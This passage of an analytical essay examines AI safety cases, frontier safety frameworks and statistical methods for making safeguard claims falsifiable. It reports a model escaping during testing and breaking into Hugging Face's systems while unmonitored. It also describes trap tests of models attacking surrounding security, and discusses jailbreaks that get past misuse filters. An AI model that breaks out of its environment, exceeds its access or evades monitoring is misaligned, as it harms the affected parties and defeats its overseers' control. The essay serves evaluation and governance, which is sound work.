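Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace. An aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and testing what happens when a bird hits a propeller is only one step. For an AI model, such a decision might be to change the training so that the model learns less about biological or nuclear weapons, or to avoid a design whose reasoning people can't read. An argument written just before release comes too late to influence either decision easily.

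Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately focused on deployment decisions but noted that developers could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training. Marie Buhl and colleagues also treat the safety case as an argument for deployment, though they briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues include steps during development and suggest a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases too, because splitting the argument can hide how one stage affects another.

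All three groups therefore allow earlier work as evidence but disagree about how much of the argument should rest on it. An example with invented numbers shows why both kinds of evidence count. Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a model lacks some dangerous ability. The developer's tests would detect the ability 60% of the time if it were there, and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and raises the reader's confidence to 71%. If a record of careful training decisions had already raised it to 80%, the same test result would take it to 91%. But late evidence can be strong on its own if the test is good enough. A test that detects the ability 95% of the time would take the reader from 50% to 95% without any record of the design.

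AI developers also have a better excuse than aircraft makers for relying on late tests. An engineer can calculate much of how a wing will behave from its drawings, but nobody can predict everything a large model will be able to do from its training data. This is a reason to test the finished model thoroughly, but developers still need to consider dangers before training, when changes are easier.

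Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers: that the system helps with weapons of mass destruction, and that it only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, the argument requires controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They took the evidence from published research, so the sketch shows where evidence about development would go, but it isn't an example of a safety case that changed a model's design.

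They also criticise a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that reviewers should read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They say the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That is a fair point about the history, but having someone argue the opposite side is close to what Leveson asked for, and it would have improved the Nimrod's safety case.

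Feakins and colleagues report a different objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that he is really objecting to safety cases treated as paperwork. This doesn't fully answer him, because a team convinced that its model is safe can keep collecting favourable evidence throughout development. Starting early gives the team more opportunities to change the design, but the team still needs someone trying to prove it wrong.

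### When an argument costs almost nothing

The Nimrod's safety case took years to write, but language models could make drafting one almost effortless. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), an early study of the idea, used a structured prose version of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which software can turn into the usual boxes and arrows. The result can look professional even if the argument is weak. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) notes that GSN makes an argument clearer but doesn't show whether the argument is good, and that standard GSN has no place to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

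The price of an argument limited how many a company could try, though it was never a reliable sign of quality. The Ministry of Defence paid £400,000 for a poor one. Suppose a reviewer accepts every argument for a safe system and 5% of those for an unsafe one. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises a reader's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to about 95%. Now suppose a company with an unsafe system has a model write 20 versions and submits them one at a time until the reviewer accepts one. If each version has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, and acceptance should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only about 61%.

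The chances would not be separate, because a reviewer who spots a flaw in the first version will look for it in the second. But the company could avoid this by testing its drafts on a model that imitates the reviewer and submitting only the one that did best. The reviewer would then see one argument without knowing about the other 19. To interpret an accepted argument, readers would need to know how many drafts the company had tried, just as readers of a mapping would need to know how many pairs of principle and feature its author had considered.

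When arguments are easy to produce, safety cases must rely more on evidence. A language model can write that programmers refuse dangerous commands, but finding out whether they do requires observing how programmers respond to such commands. This makes Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on evidence more persuasive, although readers still need an argument to see what the evidence supports.

Automation may also reduce what engineers learn from writing a safety case. Habli and colleagues suggest that the manual work, which researchers often present as a weakness, may be part of how safety cases help, because engineers who have to construct the argument come to understand their system better. If a model writes the argument and the engineers only approve it, they may learn as little as the officials who signed off the Nimrod safety case.

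Models could be more useful as critics. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using one to scan a safety case for weak points such as hurried approvals, though they haven't tried it. A model could also produce hundreds of doubts in a few minutes, including ones a person might be embarrassed to raise. Somebody would still have to investigate the doubts, and a company could choose to answer only the easy ones. A model may also be unable to find some of the most valuable doubts. The programmers at BlackBerry QNX knew that people were skipping the code check, but they hadn't written it down, and they mentioned it only when a colleague asked.

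## What do frontier AI safety frameworks map, and what do they commit to in advance?

Developers can avoid arguing backwards from a finished product by deciding, before they build a model, what to do if it turns out to be dangerous. Developers of the most capable AI models are meant to do this in frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents that explain how they assess and limit severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a framework.

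A typical framework defines a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards that a model past the threshold must have. If a company released such a model without the safeguards, outsiders could see that it had broken its commitment. A table that matches existing features to principles doesn't allow this check. But the frameworks also contain many passages that match existing practices to an outside text, often within a few lines of the actual commitments.

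### Matches and conditions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its legal duties. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the governance framework as an explanation of how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", which is close to a definition of a post hoc mapping. The fourth developer in the table is xAI, whose *Risk Management Framework* dates from August 2025.

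| Statement | Kind | Result that would show it unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Google: the framework enables AI work consistent with Google's AI Principles | Practice matched to a principle | None named |
| Google: assess a new frontier model's critical capabilities before its first external release | Condition set beforehand | A release with no assessment, unless Google judged that release low-risk |
| Google: protect the weights of a model past a threshold at the recommended security level, or at another level Google judges adequate | Condition set beforehand | None that Google couldn't answer by choosing the alternative |
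| OpenAI: the security programme is "aligned with" ISO 27001, an international standard, and supported by SOC 2 audits | Practice matched to a standard | None named, though an auditor could find a failure |
| OpenAI: halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Condition set beforehand | Continued development with no such safeguards specified |
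| Anthropic: keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as the present ones | Existing practice, with a promise to maintain it | Filters weaker than the first ones Anthropic used |
| Anthropic: get outside review of a heavily redacted risk report on a "highly capable" model | Condition set beforehand | Such a report with no outside review |
| xAI: release a model only if its dishonesty rate is below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure | Condition set beforehand | A rate of 50% or more |

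The xAI condition is the most precise in the table and probably the least reassuring. Anyone with access to the model could run the test, but a model that lies in 49% of cases would pass it. A condition has to be checkable, and it also has to be one that an unsafe model would probably fail.

The match between OpenAI's security programme and outside standards is better evidence than most matches to a principle, because one of those standards, SOC 2, involves an auditor who examines whether controls worked over a period of time. But the evidence comes from the audit rather than the match, and "aligned with" a standard is a weaker claim than "certified under" it.

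Companies also still write the older kind of mapping. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), then described voluntary actions Anthropic had taken towards them. The company's 2025 agent framework followed the same order.

### Conditions with a way out

Many of the conditions let the developer replace a test with its own judgement. For example, Google has a rule on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google can apply the recommended level of security, or it can decide that its existing security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies use for similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

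Each alternative is reasonable on its own, but together they make it much harder to learn anything from Google meeting the condition. Suppose 10% of developers with inadequate security could still show that they had reached the recommended level, and 60% could make a plausible case under one of the alternatives. If the two are independent, 64% of the inadequate developers satisfy the rule. As evidence of adequate security, satisfying the rule then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6, compared with up to 10 for reaching the recommended level. The percentages are invented, but any set of alternatives lowers the ratio.

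Google also sets "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before it gets to a dangerous level. If a model reaches one, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. The plan may include moving the threshold if Google concludes that the model is still far from the dangerous level. Sometimes this will be right, because a test can turn out to be easier than its designers expected. A reader would need to see the old threshold, the model's score and the new threshold to tell a justified change from an unjustified one.

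*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the April update as an improvement overall, mainly because the update added a lower tier of tracked capabilities and raised a security standard. The review also describes the new governance section as thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists of safeguards. Its earlier policies defined "AI Safety Levels", each with specific controls. It now writes that such lists proved "overly rigid" for future models, and that a developer should instead make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. This moves the policy closer to a safety case, which is welcome, since a company can install every control on a list and still be unsafe. The drawback is that outsiders, who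 could check whether Anthropic had a particular control, have no similar way to check whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

The best example of a commitment with a test set in advance is in a less formal document. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic said it would write a report comparing the two sets of findings, and had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after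 comparing an automated system with bug bounties run between April and September.

Anthropic could have failed publicly at this goal, and it said so beforehand. But the company graded itself and left open how to decide which set of jailbreaks was "more substantial in aggregate". Success also shows only that Anthropic is good at finding holes in its filters, not that the filters withstand attacks. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

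### When a model reached the threshold

OpenAI's halt rule was the strictest condition in the table. It applies to a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In 2025, OpenAI had written no safeguards for that level and committed to stop further development until it had. In 2026, a model triggered the rule, or came close enough to show how it works.

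On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the largest planned run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

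OpenAI delayed valuable work, which no table of principles has visibly made a company do. But it attributes the two-week pause to another event, in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Development also never stopped completely, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether that broke OpenAI's rule depends on whether those controls already counted as a Critical standard, and only OpenAI could say, because it was writing the standard at the time.

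OpenAI set the trigger in advance but wrote the required safeguards when it already had the model. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it didn't announce that it would revise it until 18 August 2026, sixteen days before it released Astra.

The evidence for release was much better than a list of safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also set traps, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. If there were 20, its true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence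 level, while 1,000 tests would lower that limit to about 0.3%.

The announcement doesn't give a pass mark. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so it may well have set one internally. Readers can see that Astra's 91.5% is better than its predecessor's result, but they can't tell what figure would have stopped the release.

The break-in at Hugging Face also shows how a mapping can be accurate but useless. On the day of the break-in, a row pairing "monitoring" with "human control" would have been true, because OpenAI did monitor its models during development, concentrating on the work it considered riskiest. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company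 had underestimated what the model could do.

The replacement rule is more informative because it is easier to break. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An auditor with the logs could count how often staff failed to pause when expected.

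On 28 September, a month after restarting the large run, OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

### Changing the commitment

OpenAI kept its threshold but filled in the safeguards late, whereas Anthropic changed its commitment. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

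Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for, so by its own account the company dropped the commitment before it became binding.

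The argument may be correct, but every developer in a race can make it about the others. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. A commitment that a company would abandon under pressure was never good evidence of how it would behave then, so readers lost less evidence in February 2026 than the change of wording suggests.

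Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. For example, it would do so if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Such evidence will be rare when several companies have similar capabilities. OpenAI's equivalent clause is stricter as written. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor.

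Smaller revisions can matter just as much. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That reason is sensible, but it would have applied equally a year earlier. The timing matters to anyone who hears that Anthropic "met ASL-3", because the standard it met was easier than the one it had previously published. Anthropic does record the change in a public changelog, so an assessor can find it.

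The threshold for automated AI research has moved too. One way to cross it is for progress to run at double the previous rate, with AI plausibly responsible. Anthropic's example is effective computing power growing 81-fold in a year, up from 9-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet this test, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. For example, if growth would have fallen to 3-fold but AI tools keep it at 9-fold, AI is doubling the rate of progress, since 9 is 3 squared, but the model does not cross the threshold.

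Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. It says the revision came from internal discussion and doesn't mention any test result. But the same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so a narrower reading also delays when outside review of a redacted report becomes mandatory.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models before using it in training, the reverse of the usual order. The company can't have worded the code to fit the behaviour of models it hadn't yet trained. Once it has trained a model on the code, testers can compare that model with earlier ones to see whether the rules changed its behaviour. They should test against the September draft as well as the final version, in case Microsoft removes the rules that prove hardest to teach.

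### What the law asks for

Three laws now apply to some of these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and a table matching existing features to principles could satisfy part of that duty. For example, a company has to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and it can do both by listing what it already does.

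The law's more demanding requirement is that a company implement and comply with its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal duty, though the company still chooses what to promise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

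In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. The framework's table lists protections against a misaligned model among the safeguards for High cyber capability, but the neighbouring column describes a risk that arises "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI denied any violation and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities. Either reading is possible, so the condition did not settle the first serious argument about whether the company had met it, even though it was written well in advance.

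Since May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework has been OpenAI's designated framework under California's SB 53. It repeats the definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word, under the name "Tier 3", but its tier table has no column for safeguards and no instruction to halt development. The halt rule appears only in the document OpenAI wrote for itself. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. A developer that departed from its stricter, voluntary policy might break a promise without clearly breaking the law, although a misleading statement about the departure could still be illegal.

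The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies for more justification. It is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Before release, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and gives the safety margins they used. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

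A table of matches could not meet that last requirement, because a company has to work out how its own argument might fail and write that down, much as a good safety case lists defeaters. OpenAI promises to document such conditions, in nearly the same words as the Code. Companies need only publish summaries of these reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see the conditions.

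The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless a company can show its model is similar to one already found safe or can't find qualified evaluators. The AI Act, which underlies the Code, allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Incident reports are useful partly because the developer doesn't choose what they are about.

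### Who checks?

In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies had set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability threshold at which they would pause development.

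These grades assess the text of the frameworks, so a company could quickly raise its score just by rewriting its framework, and one with careful but unpublished practices would score badly. The grades still have some value because nobody can hold a company to a limit it never stated, and a high score would show that the company had made promises worth checking.

The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, also looks at conduct. For its summer 2025 index, a panel of experts used public information and a questionnaire to grade seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, and no company got more than a D for its planning against existential risk. But the panel could only grade conduct that the companies disclosed, so it had much the same difficulty as a reader of a mapping. Both gradings predate the 2026 rewrites.

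Someone with access to the unpublished evidence can assess a developer's safety claims better than someone without it. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. These disagreements make the review more informative than an approval alone, because they show that METR examined the argument.

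Anthropic has since written rules for such reviews. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they shouldn't depend on it and similar companies for all their income. They see a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, approves the choice of reviewer and can request a review. Unless the Trust requests one, a review is required only for a significantly redacted report on a model that Anthropic itself has judged highly capable.

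Anthropic also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time without checking whether the report was right. Even such a limited check can be useful. In the Nimrod case, asking whether the independent adviser had read the reports would have been enough to reveal a failure.

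## What would make a mapping falsifiable?

In a falsifiable mapping, the company states in advance which observable result would show that the feature does not meet the principle. This lets a reviewer check more than procedure. Turning an ordinary table row into a falsifiable mapping takes seven steps. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method that includes most of them, though nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

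Suppose a company's chatbot has a filter, a second AI model that reads each request and blocks those seeking help with biological weapons. The company's table lists the filter beside the principle "misuse risk is adequately reduced". Srivastava ranks the evidence for a safeguard on four levels, from lowest to highest: the safeguard exists, someone has reviewed its design, someone has measured it against thresholds set beforehand, and an independent party has verified the measurement. The row about the filter reaches only the lowest level, that the safeguard exists.

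### 1. Turn the principle into a claim

The claim that misuse risk is "adequately" reduced can't be disproved until the company says how much reduction is adequate. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, advises developers to start by rewriting their policies as requirements. For example, "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming.

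That claim is still too vague to test because "prevent" has no number attached. A testable claim needs a population, a measure and a threshold. For the filter, it might be that when people without specialist training ask directly for help making a biological weapon, fewer than 1% of their requests get a harmful answer.

The population matters because a filter that stops amateurs may not stop experts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) limits its argument to novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. This definition makes it clear that the argument doesn't cover a well-funded laboratory.

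The measure needs a stated unit, such as prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate from the published figures what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

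The threshold should come from how much harm is tolerable, not from what the filter achieves. If nobody can defend an absolute figure, a company can make what Lee and colleagues call a marginal safety claim, for instance that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. This is easier to test, but it is weak evidence of safety if the old version was unsafe.

*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) provides a good final check. It lists a requirement only if the requirement describes something observable and has a direct falsifier. The 1% claim passes because enough harmful answers would refute it.

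### How many tests the claim needs

If the true miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A claim of under 1% therefore needs about 300 clean tests (exactly 299), and a claim of under 0.1% needs 2,995.

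Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events doesn't show that a treatment never causes them, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. For the filter, this means asking whether the people grading the chatbot's answers can recognise a dangerous one. If they catch only half of the dangerous answers, 300 clean tests support a bound of about 2% rather than 1%.

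Even with perfect graders, 299 clean tests are only moderate evidence. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5% is about 4.5 times as likely to produce them as one with a rate of 1%. Kaur bases the amount of evidence required on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a company should release it only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 in 100. Starting from even odds between the two miss rates, the company would need 915 clean tests to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the lower rate.

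The tests also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Suppose the 300 requests are 30 questions, each paraphrased ten times. A filter that catches one version will probably catch the others. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 requests count as about 158 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but clustering always weakens a clean result.

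### Why attackers break the calculation

An attacker who adapts violates the independence assumption, because they learn something about the filter from each refusal and use it to write the next request. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. For a second trial, the company needs a different person who knows nothing about the first campaign.

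The filter's miss rate also depends on the attacker. Someone making 100 independent attempts against a filter that misses 1% of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A clever attacker will do better by looking for the kinds of attempts the filter misses. If they find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any request, they can reuse it and post it online for others.

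For attackers like these, a better measure is the effort it takes to beat the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues have a red team, people paid to attack the system, try to get harmful requests answered while the developer records how long each takes. They then estimate the yearly risk as:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards make attacks take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days of help from an unfiltered chatbot, and a filter adds 60 days of looking for jailbreaks. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, the filter cuts the number who persist long enough by 80%.

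The 80% depends entirely on guesses about how patient attackers are. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. But the company can now also claim, for example, that a capable amateur needs at least 60 extra days, and a red team could refute that claim.

A red team's failure to beat the filter is evidence that the filter is good only if the red team would probably have beaten a bad one. Kaur recommends measuring this on a positive control, a system with a known weakness. If a red team beats 90% of bad filters and 10% of good ones, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the filter being good. If it beats 90% of bad filters and 85% of good ones, the ratio is only 1.5, so a high success rate against bad filters isn't enough to make a red team informative.

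### 2. Write down what would count as failure

The company should record its pass mark before anyone runs the test, as in preregistration. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) set a tolerance of 20% for false alarms before its evaluation. It then found none among 20 components, which gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. That result passed, but it would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

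A test of a mapping should allow more than two verdicts. Under Srivastava's rules, a claim about a rate is "supported" only if the upper bound of the result is at or below the threshold. A claim with inadequate evidence is "unresolved", which doesn't mean safe. For the filter, no misses in 299 tests would support the 1% claim, and one to six would leave it unresolved. Seven or more would refute it, because a filter that met the claim would miss that many less than 5% of the time.

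This rule can reject good filters. One with a true miss rate of 0.1% would have at least one miss in 26% of such tests. A company whose filter fails will want to run more tests, which is reasonable if it planned for this, but a company that keeps testing until the numbers look good will eventually pass by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes one solution, which is to calculate an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound is designed to hold throughout testing, so the tester can stop as soon as it falls below the threshold. In its simplest form, this method also needs independent inputs, so it doesn't solve the problem of adaptive attackers.

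The company should also list the assumptions behind the test and check them first. Otherwise it can blame any bad result on one of them. The table adapts three assumptions from Clymer and colleagues and adds one about grading.

| Assumption | Check before the test | Excuse this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble those of real attackers | Weapons specialists review the requests | "Nobody would ask that" |
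| The tested filter is the one customers get, or a weaker one | The company records both versions | "We've changed it since" |
| The red team is a fair stand-in for novice attackers | The company agrees the team's skills, budget and access | "Those attackers were too good" |
| The graders can recognise a harmful answer | They grade sample answers that specialists have already judged | "That answer wasn't really dangerous" |

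Some failures matter more than others. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) includes a falsification register, which lists the paper's claims and gives the conditions that would refute the most exposed ones. It also marks which claims, if refuted, would defeat the whole argument and which would only weaken it. In a register for the filter, a miss rate above 1% would be critical, while slow responses to jailbreak reports might only weaken the case.

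### 3. Switch the feature off

The chatbot could pass its test without any help from the filter. Suppose it gives no harmful answers in 300 tests with the filter on, and one in 300 with the filter off. The chatbot itself is refusing nearly every harmful request, so the company has credited the wrong feature. The mistake may do no harm until someone retrains the chatbot to be more helpful and trusts the filter to catch what it no longer refuses.

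Testers should therefore run the same requests with and without the filter, in a secure test environment. Srivastava gives an invented example in which 12 of 40 failures lead to harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. From the raw figures, the safeguard appears to prevent 96% of the harm. But the samples are small, and Srivastava's cautious method divides the upper bound on the harm rate with the safeguard by the lower bound without it. This gives 0.41, so the data support a reduction of only about 59%.

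If the chatbot refuses too much for the comparison to be informative, the company can test the filter on a version trained to answer everything. Clymer and colleagues use such a version as their baseline. This test shows what the filter can do alone, which may differ from what it adds to the finished product.

Overlapping safeguards make the result harder to interpret. If two filters each catch everything, switching either one off changes nothing, although removing both would be dangerous. The company then has to test with both off. It also can't assume that two imperfect safeguards fail independently. If one misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 20%, only 2% would get past both if the failures were independent. But a jailbreak that gets past one may well get past the other, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

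### 4. Work back from the principle and the hazards

So far the company has examined only the feature it already had in mind. It should also start from the principle and ask how misuse could still happen. Someone might steal the model's weights and run it without the filter. They might split a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones, or use another company's app that runs on the same model with the filter off. For each route, the mapping should list a safeguard or record that there isn't one.

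These gaps can matter more than the miss rate. The top claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on the assumption that there is only one route to serious harm, which they support with expert judgement. If the experts overlooked a route, even careful measurements of the filter would not reveal it.

The company should also look for features that work against the principle, such as a setting that lets business customers turn the filter off, and for ways the filter conflicts with other principles. For example, storing blocked messages could threaten privacy, and blocking vaccine researchers would make the product less useful to people with good reasons to ask.

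False alarms need their own threshold, because a filter that blocks every request would pass all 300 tests. The company might add that the filter must block fewer than 2% of ordinary questions from biology students. Meeting both thresholds is much harder than meeting either one alone.

People find conflicts like these hard to spot. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training course in which participants identify the ethical issues in an AI project, match them to standard requirements and choose measures to address them. Participants often struggled to say where requirements conflicted. The course now leaves that task until they have matched the issues and considered measures, when they have something concrete to compare.

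### 5. Let other people do the matching

Independent raters should see the lists of features and principles, but not the company's matches. If they don't connect the filter with reduced misuse, the connection probably depends on the company's own reading of the principle.

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

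Suppose two raters agree on 70% of the possible matches. If each says "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, meaning they achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. The two coders in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) reached kappas of 0.73 to 0.84 when sorting material about fairness requirements into themes.

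People may agree less about matches to ethical principles. Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot sessions with groups including engineers, students, policymakers and members of research ethics committees. Participants had difficulty matching issues to requirements, and during discussion they sometimes moved an issue from one requirement to another, for instance from privacy to well-being. Lawyers tended to begin with privacy and non-discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness and safety. Some disagreements remained after participants compared their reasons.

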